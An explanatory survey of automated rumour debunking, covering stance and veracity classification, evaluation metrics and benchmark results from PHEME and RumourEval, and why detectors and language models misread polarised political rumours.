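# Automated rumour debunking in polarised politics and why stance and credibility detection degrade

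## How does software try to debunk a rumour, and what makes a topic polarised?

Automated rumour debunking uses software to find unverified claims online, estimate whether they are true, and flag or correct the false ones. Researchers built most of the early systems for disasters and breaking news, where a false report can do harm within the hour. The same methods must now also handle rumours about elections, vaccines and protests. On those subjects, the people who reply to a rumour, the outlets that report it and sometimes the experts who judge it may have taken sides before it appeared.

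*Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2017) defines a rumour as information that is unverified when people post it. It may turn out to be true, false or partly false, or it may never be resolved. Misinformation is false by definition, and disinformation is false information intended to harm. Hardalov, Arora and colleagues (2021) also use this distinction in *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification*. Veracity is whether a rumour is true, false or still unverified. Stance is the position a post takes towards the rumour. Credibility is a person's or system's estimate of how likely a source or message is to be correct.

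Early work confused veracity with credibility, which is easy to do. In *Information Credibility on Twitter*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2011) trained one of the first classifiers on the judgements of paid crowd workers, who saw ten tweets on a news topic and said whether they believed the story. The researchers kept a label if five of seven workers agreed. In a trial round, almost every story was rated "likely to be true", so they removed that option and made the workers choose among the others. The classifier predicted whether people believed a story, rather than whether it was true, with precision and recall of 70 to 80 per cent. Expert checking is slower and gives different answers. Zubiaga and Ji (2014) found that crowd workers lean towards "true" even when the information is inaccurate.

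Debunking a rumour also differs from checking a politician's statement. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) open *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* with Donald Trump's claim in a 2020 debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs while Obama and Biden "brought back nothing". The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rated it false and put Trump's gain before the pandemic at about 450,000. Its staff had a named speaker, exact words, a date and years of published job counts, but even a check like this can take hours or days. A rumour often starts without any of these, its wording changes as people pass it on, and the document that would settle it may not exist until hours later. In *RumourEval 2019*, the report on a contest for rumour-checking systems, Gorrell, Kochkina and colleagues (2019) distinguish rumour checking from other fact-checking by this time pressure and by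 the role of users' reactions to one another.

### One rumour, four steps

Suppose that at 2:10 p.m. on election day somebody posts that the polling station at Maple Street school has run out of ballots and is sending voters home. The rumour is false. The station ran low, but a van brought more ballots and everyone in the queue voted. The standard design for debunking software, set out in a survey by Zubiaga and colleagues, handles such a rumour in four steps.

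The first step is rumour detection, in which a classifier marks each post in a stream as rumour or non-rumour, without yet assessing whether it is true. One method from 2015 used five hand-written text patterns to find replies such as "is this true?" and grouped similar ones together. This method misses any rumour that nobody questions. A later method classifies each new post about an event using the posts that came before it. An election office that already knows about the Maple Street story can skip this step.

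Rumour tracking then gathers the posts that discuss the claim. A search for "Maple Street" and "ballots" will also return a parent's complaint about the school car park and posts about a ballot shortage in another state, so a second classifier filters out unrelated posts.

The third step is stance classification, which gives each post one of four labels:

- **Support**: the author backs the claim ("they turned my mother away too").
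- **Deny**: the author says it is wrong ("voted there ten minutes ago, stacks of ballots").
- **Query**: the author asks for evidence ("who told you this?").
- **Comment**: the author adds nothing clear about whether the claim is true ("this country is finished").

Rumour stance detection classifies a post's stance towards the claim itself. Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 8*, contrast this with an earlier contest in which systems had to decide whether a tweet was for or against Hillary Clinton. A voter can loathe the county clerk and still report that the ballots are there. Stance also differs from agreement with the previous post, since somebody who writes "absolutely!" under a denial is denying the rumour. People find the labelling hard too, and the annotators for the 2017 contest agreed 63.7 per cent of the time. *Rumor Stance Classification in Online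 Social Networks* (2022) lists other tasks that are also called "stance detection", such as comparing a headline with the body of a news article.

The last step, veracity classification, labels the rumour true, false or unverified, often with a confidence between 0 and 1. NileTMRG, which tied for the best score on this step in the 2017 contest, used a simple linear classifier. Its inputs were the words of the original post, the presence or absence of a link and of a hashtag, and the shares of replies that supported, denied and queried the claim. If the Maple Street post draws 40 replies, of which 12 support the claim, 6 deny it, 4 query it and 18 only comment, those shares are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. At half past two such a classifier might well return "true". By four, when the county has put out a statement and people are pasting it into the thread, it might return "false".

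That drift is realistic. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) found that users tended to support every rumour until it was confirmed or debunked, and only then distinguished true rumours from false ones reasonably well.

### What a system can go on

A veracity classifier can draw on crowd reaction, on the record of the sources, and on evidence from outside the conversation.

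Crowd reaction means the stance of the replies and the way the claim spreads. A system that relies on it assumes that people meet false rumours with more denial and doubt than true ones. The idea has early support from the Chilean earthquake of 2010. Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, in *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*, compared seven confirmed stories with seven false rumours from the days after the quake. Very few tweets denied the confirmed stories, while around half of the tweets about the false rumours were denials. (The 2017 survey gives 38 per cent for the same case study. The contrast is large on either figure.)

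Software can judge a claim by its source's record, on the assumption that a source's past conduct or standing predicts whether it is right this time. In practice, systems have often used stand-ins for that record. The 2011 Twitter classifier used the account's age, its number of followers, whether it was verified, and whether the post linked to one of the hundred most popular web domains. These all measure prominence rather than how often the source has been right.

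Outside evidence is anything beyond the posts themselves, such as the county's statement, official statistics or an encyclopedia. This approach assumes that some collection of documents is trustworthy and covers the claim. Guo and colleagues point out that most fact-checking systems take this for granted. These systems treat whatever the chosen collection contains as evidence, and claims that agree with it as true.

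### From crisis tweets to language models

The Chilean study labelled tweets by hand. In 2011 Qazvinian and colleagues built the first automatic stance classifier, using about 10,000 tweets on five rumours, including the claim that Barack Obama is Muslim. PHEME, a three-year project that the European Commission funded from 2014, then produced the dataset that much later work relies on. It contains 330 conversation threads, with 4,842 tweets, about nine events ranging from the Charlie Hebdo shooting to a secret Prince concert in Toronto that never happened. Journalists identified the rumours and marked each story true, false or unverified once a consensus about the facts had emerged. The RumourEval contests grew out of this material. In 2017 eight teams entered the stance task. Five entered the main veracity task, where the best score was 0.536, lower than the 0.571 a system would have scored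 by always giving the most common answer. The 2019 contest added Reddit threads and received 22 entries. Its two best stance systems used early language models, OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT. Today's models can search the web and attempt the whole pipeline. X and Meta have also adopted Community Notes, in which users write and rate the corrections.

### Why accuracy misleads

The organisers changed how they scored stance between the two contests, and the 2017 winner's results show why. In *Turing at SemEval-2017 Task 8*, Kochkina, Liakata and Augenstein (2017) report how their system labelled the 1,049 test posts. In the table below, rows show the annotators' labels and columns show the system's.

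| Annotators' label | Support | Deny | Query | Comment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 26 | 0 | 1 | 67 | 94 |
| Deny | 2 | 0 | 1 | 68 | 71 |
| Query | 1 | 0 | 36 | 69 | 106 |
| Comment | 6 | 0 | 12 | 760 | 778 |
| Total | 35 | 0 | 50 | 964 | 1,049 |

Accuracy is the share of posts given the right label. The winning system scored (26 + 0 + 36 + 760) / 1,049, or 0.784. Labelling every post "comment" would have scored 778 / 1,049, or 0.742. The winner labelled 44 more posts correctly than that, but it identified none of the 71 denials.

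Precision and recall are calculated separately for each label. For support, precision is the share of posts the system labelled "support" that really were support (26 of 35, or 0.74), and recall is the share of real supports it found (26 of 94, or 0.28). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower figure and is 0.40 for support. F1 is 0.46 for queries, 0.87 for comments and 0 for denials. Macro F1 is the plain average of the four, 0.43, so each label counts equally however rare it is. The program that always answers "comment" drops to 0.21 on this measure.

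Macro F1 is better than accuracy for this job, but it can still hide a failure to detect denials, which matters most. In *Measuring What Counts*, Scarton, Silva and Bontcheva (2020) rescored the 2017 entries and found that the best by macro F1, at 0.467, caught 1 per cent of the denials; its results on the other labels had kept its average up. They suggest, among other measures, multiplying the four recalls together and taking the fourth root, so that a system which misses every post of any one kind scores zero. By this measure the contest winner scores zero and NileTMRG comes first, although its accuracy of 0.709 is lower than that of the baseline that ignores the text. This ranking seems more sensible for debunking, because finding a reply such as "I was there and it isn't so" is more useful than correctly labelling many asides.

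### Polarised topics

A topic is polarised when people divide into opposed camps and their judgement of one claim helps predict their judgement of many others. Disagreement alone is not enough. In October 2014 Twitter users argued over whether the footballer Michael Essien had caught Ebola, but the side somebody took would have been almost no help in predicting their other beliefs. By contrast, somebody who believes the Maple Street rumour may well also believe that a second county threw away postal ballots and that machines in a third switched votes. The three claims have no facts in common, but they are linked by which party each would embarrass.

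A topic can be hard, upsetting or short of evidence without being polarised. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, a rumour spread that the rain might carry harmful chemicals, which few lay people could judge for themselves. The Germanwings crash of 2015 caused grief and anger, but people had not formed opposing camps over it. When Vladimir Putin was not seen in public for ten days that March, rumours multiplied because hardly anyone was in a position to know the truth. The psychologists Allport and Postman proposed in the 1940s that the amount of rumour about a subject varies with its importance times the ambiguity of the evidence. Both can be high where nobody has taken sides, as in the hours after an earthquake. Among PHEME's nine events, the Ferguson unrest, which followed a white police officer's killing of a Black teenager, probably comes closest to a polarised topic, and researchers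 can measure how detectors perform on one event compared with another. Polarisation also varies in degree and from place to place, so a claim that divides American voters may not divide Danish ones.

A claim about a polarised topic can still be checkable, meaning that readily available evidence could settle it. The Maple Street claim is easily checkable because there will be a delivery receipt for the extra ballots and a register of who voted. But voters who expect the other party to suppress votes will have different suspicions about the register from voters who expect the other party to allege suppression falsely. If the clerk who kept the register holds office for one party, half the town may not accept it at all, while the other half will consider it the best kind of outside evidence.

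People can split in the same way over official numbers. On the manufacturing claim, PolitiFact credited Obama and Biden with 916,000 jobs by counting from the start of the recovery. Counting from their inauguration, in the middle of a recession, gives a much worse figure from the same published series. The rumour about Obama's religion involves no such dispute over method. Obama has said many times that he is a Christian, yet Zubiaga and colleagues use the rumour as their example of one that no evidence has debunked to everyone's satisfaction. A system that relies only on replies would struggle to distinguish such a claim from one that really lacks evidence, because people keep supporting and denying both.

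## Do rumour detectors perform worse on politically divided topics?

There is little evidence on whether rumour detectors perform worse on politically divided topics, though it seems obvious that they would. A proper test would run one fixed system on divided and undivided topics and compare the scores. Most papers on rumour detection report a single score across all topics. The few that report separate scores do so by news event or subject, without measuring how divided opinion was on each claim. For rumours on social media, the closest to a direct test is a comparison of five news events in the PHEME dataset, including the 2014 unrest in Ferguson, Missouri. Of the five events, Ferguson is where one system scores worst and another scores best.

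### Ferguson against four other events

Researchers usually test veracity classifiers on PHEME by training the system on all the events but one, scoring it on the event left out, and repeating this for each event. To test it on Ferguson, for example, they train it on the Ottawa shooting, the Sydney siege, the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. A random split would put Ferguson threads in both the training and test sets, so a system could score well by memorising details of the story. Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models*, put the difference between the two methods at up to about 38 per cent.

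Two studies give results for each event. Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018), in *All-in-one*, trained a neural network on rumour detection, stance and veracity together. Dougrez-Lewis, Liakata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Latent Topics for Twitter Rumour Veracity Classification*, built a network designed to separate what a tweet is about from how its author writes. The table shows each system's macro F1 beside the number of rumour threads with each truth label. The "fixed answer" column shows the macro F1 from giving every rumour the event's most common label.

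| Event | True | False | Unverified | Fixed answer | 2018 system | 2021 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo | 193 | 116 | 149 | 0.198 | 0.327 | 0.351 |
| Sydney siege | 382 | 86 | 54 | 0.282 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| Ferguson | 10 | 8 | 266 | 0.322 | 0.189 | 0.372 |
| Ottawa shooting | 329 | 72 | 69 | 0.275 | 0.352 | 0.304 |
| Germanwings crash | 94 | 111 | 33 | 0.212 | 0.429 | 0.281 |

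Ferguson was the hardest event for every system in the 2018 comparison. Kochkina and colleagues attributed this to its unusual mix of labels: 94 per cent of its rumours were unverified, compared with 18 per cent in the other four events. A classifier that has learned to expect mostly true rumours will do badly on such data whether or not the topic is politically divisive. One such classifier labelled a third of the Ferguson rumours correctly and identified none of the eight false ones.

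The 2021 system scored highest on Ferguson, but that result is no more informative. It scored 0.906 on unverified rumours, 0.080 on true ones and 0.129 on false ones, so its average came mostly from one label. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues had given rare labels extra weight in training, which may have made the system more likely to answer "unverified". Even so, it beat giving every rumour the same label by only 0.05. Germanwings, the least political of the five events, went from the best score in 2018 to the worst in 2021.

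The samples are also far too small to show whether political division affects performance. Ferguson has 18 rumours with a known outcome, eight of them false, so catching one more false rumour would raise recall on that label by 12.5 percentage points. Ferguson is the only strongly divided event in the set, and it would come last about one time in five even if division had no effect.

In an earlier test of a different system, described in the PHEME project's final *Evaluation report* (Derczynski, Lukasik and colleagues, 2017), accuracy on Ferguson was 94.3 per cent, second only to Germanwings and above the five-event average of 89.3. That test classified single tweets and allowed other rumours from the same event into the training data. When the team held out whole events and classified rumours instead of tweets, overall accuracy fell to 73.7 per cent. The team made both changes at once, so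 the separate effect of each is unclear, and it gave no breakdown by event.

Political division may have contributed to the label mix for Ferguson, where many rumours perhaps stayed unverified because the two camps would not accept the same evidence. But a simple lack of information led to almost the same share of unverified rumours about Putin's disappearance, at 117 of 126 threads.

### Larger losses on unfamiliar data

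Detectors lose much more accuracy when they move to a new dataset, whether or not the new material is political. Kochkina and colleagues tested five systems, with their original settings, on PHEME and two other Twitter collections, Twitter15 and Twitter16, whose truth labels come from debunking sites such as Snopes. One of the strongest was BiGCN, a network that models how a rumour spreads through replies. When trained and tested on different parts of Twitter15, it labelled 88.6 per cent of threads correctly. When trained on Twitter15 and tested on PHEME, it labelled only 17.9 per cent correctly, whereas calling every PHEME thread a non-rumour would have scored 62.6 per cent. Accuracy fell less in the other direction, from 55.5 per cent within PHEME to 40.0 per cent on Twitter15. This is because the PHEME score was already less inflated, having come from tests on events left out of training.

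The researchers then built a harder test, COVID-RV, from 775 Twitter conversations in 2020 about 62 false claims on the coronavirus. Always answering "true" gives a macro F1 of 0.285 on this test. No system scored higher, and the only one that matched it also answered "true" every time.

Party politics cannot be the main reason, since the researchers had removed claims about political parties, governments, religious groups and ethnicities. Some of the remaining claims were still divisive, such as the claim that chloroquine cures COVID-19. Part of the collapse comes from how the test works. The systems could answer "unverified", and in most versions "non-rumour", but COVID-RV contains neither label. Its "true" conversations are also unusual because they begin with a tweet that rejects one of the false claims.

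With three labelled conversations per claim in the training data, BERT's accuracy rose from 3 to 60 per cent. This overstates the improvement, because BERT now labelled most rumours "false". It correctly identified 98 per cent of the false rumours but only 16 per cent of the true ones.

Detectors also do worse when their training and test rumours come from different periods. *It's about Time* (2023) re-tests detectors on four standard rumour benchmarks in English and Chinese, splitting the data by date instead of at random. Scores drop substantially on all four, which suggests that random splits had overstated the detectors' performance. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) adds a backward split, which trains a system on the newest rumours and tests it on the oldest. The PHEME test on Ferguson is similar, because Ferguson is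 the earliest of the five events and the system is trained only on later ones. Kochkina and colleagues point out that topic and time cannot be separated here, because a new rumour nearly always concerns a new subject.

### Language models on political and other claims

All of these scores are out of date, because the systems behind them learned from a few thousand threads, while current language models also use general knowledge. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that compare current models across subjects have reached different conclusions about whether politics is especially hard.

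The clearest evidence of worse performance on politics comes from *FACT-AUDIT* (2025), which uses AI agents to write test cases and adapt them to the model being tested. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had its highest failure rate on politics, at 52.7 per cent, and its rates on finance and law were also relatively high. This result covers only one weak model, tested on machine-written material.

In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) asked five models to judge 61,514 real claims in 30 languages. GPT-3.5 did worst on economy and environment, where it got 37.1 per cent of claims wrong, compared with 21.9 per cent on health and pandemics. Politics and governance was the largest of the five subjects but not the hardest. Language and wording mattered at least as much as subject. Error rates ranged from 12.5 per cent in Dutch to 49.9 per cent in Serbian, and were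 about twice as high for claims stated as fact as for claims worded as opinion. GPT-4o, the best of the five models, was right 73 per cent of the time when it gave a verdict, but it gave none on 43 per cent of claims.

Subject labels like these don't reliably show which topics are politically divided. A claim about manufacturing jobs under Trump and Obama would probably count as economy, and many pandemic claims split American voters along party lines. The same problem affects *ConsistencyAI* (2025), which measures whether models give the same facts to users from different demographic groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Its results only partly fit the idea that contested subjects are harder. Abortion access (0.839) and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict (0.841) score low and the US trade deficit scores high (0.925), but a question about how housing costs are changing has the lowest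 score, 0.821. The paper attributes such results partly to the number of different sources on a topic. The scores also don't measure accuracy, since a model can give everyone the same wrong answer.

In the most careful comparison, Lai's *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), some models performed worse on entertainment news than on hard news, which includes politics and crime. The study counted how often four recent models called genuine articles from a single dataset fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly rejected entertainment stories more often than hard news by 10.1 percentage points and GPT-5.2 by 8.8, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Lai also cites a 2018 experiment in which Pérez-Rosas and colleagues left out one subject at a time, and politics was among the subjects where detectors held up best. Neither study separates divided politics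 from political news in general, so detectors could still perform worse on the most contested stories.

Some of the newest studies cannot show whether detectors perform worse on politically divided topics because they cover only politics. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), for example, compares 15 recent models on claims that PolitiFact had rated.

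### Rival explanations, and a test that could exclude them

If a future study finds that a detector performs worse on politically divided topics, researchers would have to rule out several more ordinary causes before attributing the result to division.

Unfamiliar vocabulary is the best documented. Kochkina and colleagues measured how far the words in a test set differ from those in the training set, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

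D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is word i's share of the test text and qᵢ its share of the training text. If "ballots" makes up 1 per cent of the test text and 0.01 per cent of the training text, it adds 0.01 × log₂(100), or about 0.07, to the distance. The distance is zero when the two sets use words in identical proportions. Across 13 pairings of training and test data, it correlated with average accuracy at −0.76. Political rumours constantly bring new names and slogans, so a detector could fail on them because of unfamiliar vocabulary alone. A fair comparison would need divided and undivided claims equally far from the training data.

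The claims would also need the same proportions of true, false and unverified rumours, as Ferguson shows. Running the analysis again without matching the unverified share would be sensible, because matching it would hide a real effect if political division keeps rumours from being settled.

Noisy truth labels are harder to deal with. For *All-in-one*, one researcher labelled the rumours from the five large PHEME events and agreed with the journalists' verdicts only 60 to 65 per cent of the time. If labels are less reliable on divided topics, measured accuracy will fall even when the detector is no worse. The best protection is to choose claims that can be settled by a document, such as a delivery receipt for ballots, and to have checkers from both political sides confirm the verdict.

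Collection rules can also create a performance gap between events. *ISBC* (2026), which still uses the five PHEME events, notes that tweets about four of them needed 100 retweets to enter the dataset, while tweets about Germanwings needed only 25. Ferguson threads average about 21 tweets and Germanwings threads about 10, so a system that reads replies gets about twice as much input per thread for Ferguson.

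Under those conditions, a simple test would run a frozen system on pairs of claims, matching each politically divided claim with an undivided one from the same week and platform. The rumour that Maple Street school has run out of ballots might be paired with a rumour that a school across town has run out of lunches. Researchers would then survey supporters of both parties to measure how differently they judge each claim, instead of assuming division from the subject. The sample size should be the number of separate claims, because a thousand threads about one story still cover only one story. An analysis that ignored the pairing would need roughly 350 claims in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 70 and 60 per cent accuracy. Accounting for good pairs would reduce that number.

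Regression can adjust for differences that pairing misses. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025) uses regression to estimate the chance that each of seven language models judges a health claim correctly, with separate terms for the model, the topic and the source. Adding a term for political division, as measured by surveys, would show whether division predicts errors after adjusting for the other terms.

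Even then, divisive claims might be harder for a reason nobody measured. A stronger design would follow the same claims in two countries that share a language but where only one public is divided over them. In an invented example, a system gets 62 per cent of the divisive claims and 70 per cent of the control claims right in American threads, and 69 and 71 per cent in Irish ones. The estimated effect of division is (62 − 70) − (69 − 71), or −6 points. The subtraction removes anything that makes the claims hard in both countries.

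An experiment would be even easier with language models that judge a claim from its text. Lai had entertainment stories rewritten in the style of hard news, with the facts unchanged, and found that the models' verdicts changed only slightly and inconsistently. A similar experiment could swap the party that a claim embarrasses, keep the claim and evidence otherwise the same, and check whether the verdict changes. This would show whether the model reacts to political cues, but not how a system that depends on replies would perform, because real people would have to write the replies and would react to the party names too.

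## Why does software misread who supports and who denies a political rumour?

Software often misreads replies to political rumours because it relies on signals that only loosely track the writer's view of the claim. It may classify hostility towards a politician as a denial of the rumour, or interpret a sarcastic remark literally. It may also have learned to treat "fake news" as a sign of denial, but the phrase is a less reliable sign once people use it as a general insult. Some replies are so ambiguous that even careful human readers disagree about them.

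### How a stance classifier works

A stance classifier takes a reply, usually with some of the surrounding conversation, and returns one of the four stance labels. Branch-LSTM, the system that won the 2017 RumourEval contest, splits the tree of replies into branches, each running from the original post to a final reply. It converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its words, then processes the posts in order, carrying forward a summary of the earlier ones. In principle, this lets it label "absolutely!" under a denial as a denial.

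Later classifiers start from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, such as BERTweet, which was trained on tweets. The simplest kind takes the original post and the reply as a pair and gives each label a probability. For "who told you this?" it might give query 0.85 and comment 0.10, with the rest split between support and deny. Researchers fine-tune the model by adjusting its internal weights until its predictions fit a set of labelled replies. The model will learn any pattern that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to the claim.

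A prompted language model can skip this training. The prompt defines the labels, supplies the post and the reply, and asks for one label. It may also include worked examples or ask the model to reason step by step. Small changes in the prompt can greatly affect performance. Li (2026), in *Multilingual and Multi-Domain Rumour Stance Classification*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, found that one model did better on RumourEval with the labels "endorse, deny, query, neutral" than with the usual four. Ameen, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *TruthStance*, tested prompts on conversations from Truth Social, which Donald Trump's media company runs. When they added examples to a prompt that already asked for reasoning, the macro F1 of OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.671 to 0.318, while that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.706 to 0.783.

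### Disliking the politician and denying the claim

Suppose a candidate for county clerk posts a rumour that Maple Street has run out of ballots. The invented replies below show how a person's stance on the rumour can differ from their attitude to the candidate.

| Reply | Towards the rumour | Towards the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| "You're a fraud and I'd never vote for you, but yes, they sent me home." | Support | Against |
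| "You've got my vote, but I was there at two and they had plenty." | Deny | For |
| "Oh no, 'no ballots left'! I hear the sea has run out of water too." | Deny | Unclear |
| "The fake news won't cover this. They turned my mother away." | Support | Unclear |
| "Fake news from a fake candidate with a fake tan." | Unclear | Against |

A classifier that relies on hostile words will probably get the first reply wrong. The third denies the rumour by repeating it, so it shares many words with the original post and contains no phrase such as "that's false". In the fourth, "fake news" is an insult to the press, and the person replying believes the rumour. The last could be a denial or just abuse.

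Real replies have the same features. Li's thesis includes a thread about a post that condemned the decision to let fruit pickers travel to Ireland during the pandemic. One person told the post's author "I don't like you or your policies" but agreed completely with the statement, and the annotators labelled the reply as support. Another congratulated the author on moving to Europe and making a difference there, then complained that the author still couldn't be bothered to check facts. The annotators labelled this reply a denial, although most of its words are praise.

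A few such errors can change the apparent balance of opinion in a thread. In the example thread from the first section, 12 replies supported the rumour and 6 denied it. If a classifier mistakes three hostile supporters for deniers, it counts nine of each, and the rumour looks evenly disputed.

### Denials that people can recognise without the rumour

Readers can recognise many denials without knowing what the rumour is. For *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, Li and Scarton (2023) showed two annotators replies from the RumourEval 2019 Twitter data with the original posts hidden. The annotators labelled each reply's stance and said whether they would need the original post to work it out. Li and Scarton counted a reply as recognisable on its own only if the annotator didn't need the original post and chose the same label as the official one. In the test set, 66 of the 92 denials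 (72 per cent) met this standard, as did 35 of 69 (51 per cent) in the validation set, which researchers use to tune systems before the final test. Typical examples were "Fake news" and "This is false". Far fewer supporting replies met the standard, 13 per cent in the test set and 29 per cent in the validation set.

A classifier can therefore find a lot of denials while ignoring the claim. Li and Scarton fine-tuned one version of BERTweet on replies alone and another on replies paired with the original posts. They used a score called F2, which resembles F1 but gives recall more influence than precision:

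F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The overall score, weighted F2, averages the F2 scores for the four labels, with weights of 0.40 each for support and deny, 0.15 for query and 0.05 for comment. The version that never received the original post scored 0.477, against 0.435 for the version that did. Its F2 was 0.894 on denials that people could recognise without the post, but only 0.206 on denials that depended on it.

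The other version received the original post but made little use of it. Li and Scarton swapped each original post for one about a different rumour and checked whether the predicted label changed. The label stayed the same for 95 per cent of the self-explanatory denials, which is reasonable, but also for 83 per cent of the denials that depended on the post. Some of those predictions were already wrong before the swap.

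Li and Scarton tried to fix this by training a second model mainly on the replies that the reply-only model found hard. They weighted each training reply by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the reply-only model gave to the correct label. A plain "fake news" with p = 0.95 would have a weight of only 0.05, while a subtle reply with p = 0.20 would have a weight of 0.80. Combining the two models raised the overall score to 0.510. Among replies that depended on the original post, F2 rose from 0.294 to 0.399 for supporting replies, but only from 0.206 to 0.211 for denials.

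Relying on stock phrases works as long as people use them as they did in the training data. Suppose 90 of every 100 training replies containing "fake news" deny the rumour, so the classifier learns to label any reply with the phrase as a denial. If partisans in an election thread use it as a routine insult, perhaps only 50 in 100 will be denials, and half of these labels will be wrong. A model that ignores the original post cannot tell many of these insults from real denials. The errors could also favour one side. If one party's supporters use the phrase more often, rumours posted by their opponents will look more disputed than they are.

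This last step is an inference, because Li and Scarton's test rumours were about natural disasters and their study did not measure partisan use of the phrase. The phrase also sometimes keeps its literal meaning in political arguments. One reply in the Irish fruit-picker thread attacked the author's motives and used the hashtags "lies" and "fakenews", and the annotators judged it to be a denial.

### From breaking news to Irish politics

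Li's thesis includes a more direct test of stance classifiers on political rumours. Li and colleagues at Sheffield and Dublin City University collected 1,151 replies to 16 posts that spread 14 rumours in Ireland, about subjects including Brexit, Irish politics, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. About 36 per cent of the replies were denials, compared with 6 per cent in the RumourEval 2019 test set. Li then tested eight classifiers trained on RumourEval, and several prompted language models, on both sets. The table gives the weighted F2 of four of them.

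| System | RumourEval 2019 | Irish rumours |
|---|---|---|
| branch-LSTM | 0.287 | 0.134 |
| BERTweet, fine-tuned | 0.512 | 0.310 |
| Li and Scarton's combined model | 0.483 | 0.391 |
| Llama-3 (8B), prompted | 0.305 | 0.478 |

All eight trained classifiers did much worse on the Irish rumours, and their main weakness was failing to recognise supporting replies. Recall on these replies fell by 66 to 100 per cent of its earlier value, and branch-LSTM found none. Li and Scarton's combined model declined the least, so giving more weight to the claim may help classifiers on new subjects.

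Llama-3, a small open model from Meta, scored highest of any system on the Irish data, but it did so by labelling most replies as denials. It found 90 per cent of the real denials, but also labelled 67 per cent of the supporting replies and 68 per cent of the comments as denials. Given the number of replies in each class, these rates mean that it labelled about three-quarters of the whole set "deny", roughly twice the true share. Weighted F2 penalises this only lightly because it favours recall and gives comments almost no weight. Anybody using this model to gauge reactions to a Brexit rumour would conclude that hardly anyone believed it.

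As with the earlier transfer tests, political division may not explain these losses. Li deliberately sampled more replies from conversations whose vocabulary differed from RumourEval's. Most of the original posts also spread false rumours, which probably attracted more denials.

Li also found a fairly easy way to recover much of the loss. Li had Llama-2, an older Meta model, write ten replies of each stance to each of a dozen posts spreading rumours in Ireland, then fine-tuned another BERTweet classifier on them. Li next used the classifier to label 3,000 real replies and trained it further on the labels with the highest confidence. Its weighted F2 on the Irish set rose from 0.252 to 0.572. This is a large gain given how poor the artificial replies were. People who checked a sample agreed with the intended stance only 64 per cent of the time, and only about half the time for denials. The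 method needs example posts from the new subject, so it would be less useful in the first hour of an unfamiliar rumour.

Performance also varies by language. *SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,516 pairs of posts and replies in nine languages, linked to 2,156 fact-checked claims. The most common subjects were the war in Ukraine, COVID-19 and American elections. The best model tested, Google's Gemma2-9B, had a macro F1 of 0.545 in Spanish and 0.447 in Hindi. It identified denials better than support in every language except Hindi. In English, its F1 was 0.719 for denials and 0.511 for support. This fits the finding that people often deny a rumour explicitly, while support is more likely to depend on context. Translating the posts into English first improved the results for most models in the thesis.

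### Lessons from stance towards politicians

Two studies from 2025 show in more detail how language models misread political posts. Both measure stance towards politicians or policies, not rumours, so their error rates don't apply directly to rumour stance.

Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *POLITISKY24*, used language models to label Bluesky users as for, against or neither towards Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. For each user and candidate, their system retrieved the five posts that seemed most supportive and the five that seemed most critical, then gave them to a model to judge. The best model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3, agreed with human experts 81.2 per cent of the time on a validation set of 446 users. The researchers sorted its errors by cause, and three causes covered nearly 80 per cent of them:

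- **Reasoning** (32.9 per cent of errors): the model drew the wrong conclusion from the posts, particularly when they were sarcastic or ironic.
- **Subjectivity** (24.6 per cent): the posts had more than one valid reading. One user planned to vote for Harris but wrote "I hate Harris". The model chose "for" and the experts chose "neither".
- **Missing context** (21.0 per cent): the retrieved posts were not good enough to settle the question.

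These are shares of the errors, so reasoning failures affected only about 6 per cent of all labels. The figure could be higher for ordinary users, because the researchers chose validation users by their hashtags, and people who use political hashtags may state their views more clearly. The model also labelled 19.2 per cent of the "neither" cases as "for", typically because someone had shared good news about a candidate without endorsing that candidate.

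The causes probably apply to rumours even though the percentages don't. Sarcasm about a ballot shortage is just as hard to detect. Someone who shares a report that Maple Street has run out of ballots may be passing on news without vouching for it, like the users who shared news about a candidate. The missing context would differ, since a rumour classifier usually needs the earlier posts in the thread more than the author's history.

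The second study asked whether models judge an author's politics partly by how the author writes. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, gave five models posts about politicians and subjects such as abortion and marijuana, and asked whether each post was for or against. They measured how simple the writing was with the Flesch reading-ease formula, which uses the length of sentences and words. They also used software to identify posts that resembled African American English. They then compared how often a model recognised a given stance in one group of posts and in the others:

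EO = P(model says "against" | author is against, group A) − P(model says "against" | author is against, other groups)

Equal opportunity (EO) compares how often a model recognises a stance in two groups, and zero means it does so equally often in both. If a model recognised 50 per cent of the opponents of marijuana who wrote simply and 80 per cent of those who didn't, EO for simple writing would be −0.30. The actual figure for Mistral, a small open model, reached −0.4. Most of the models tended to associate simple writing with support for marijuana and complex writing with opposition.

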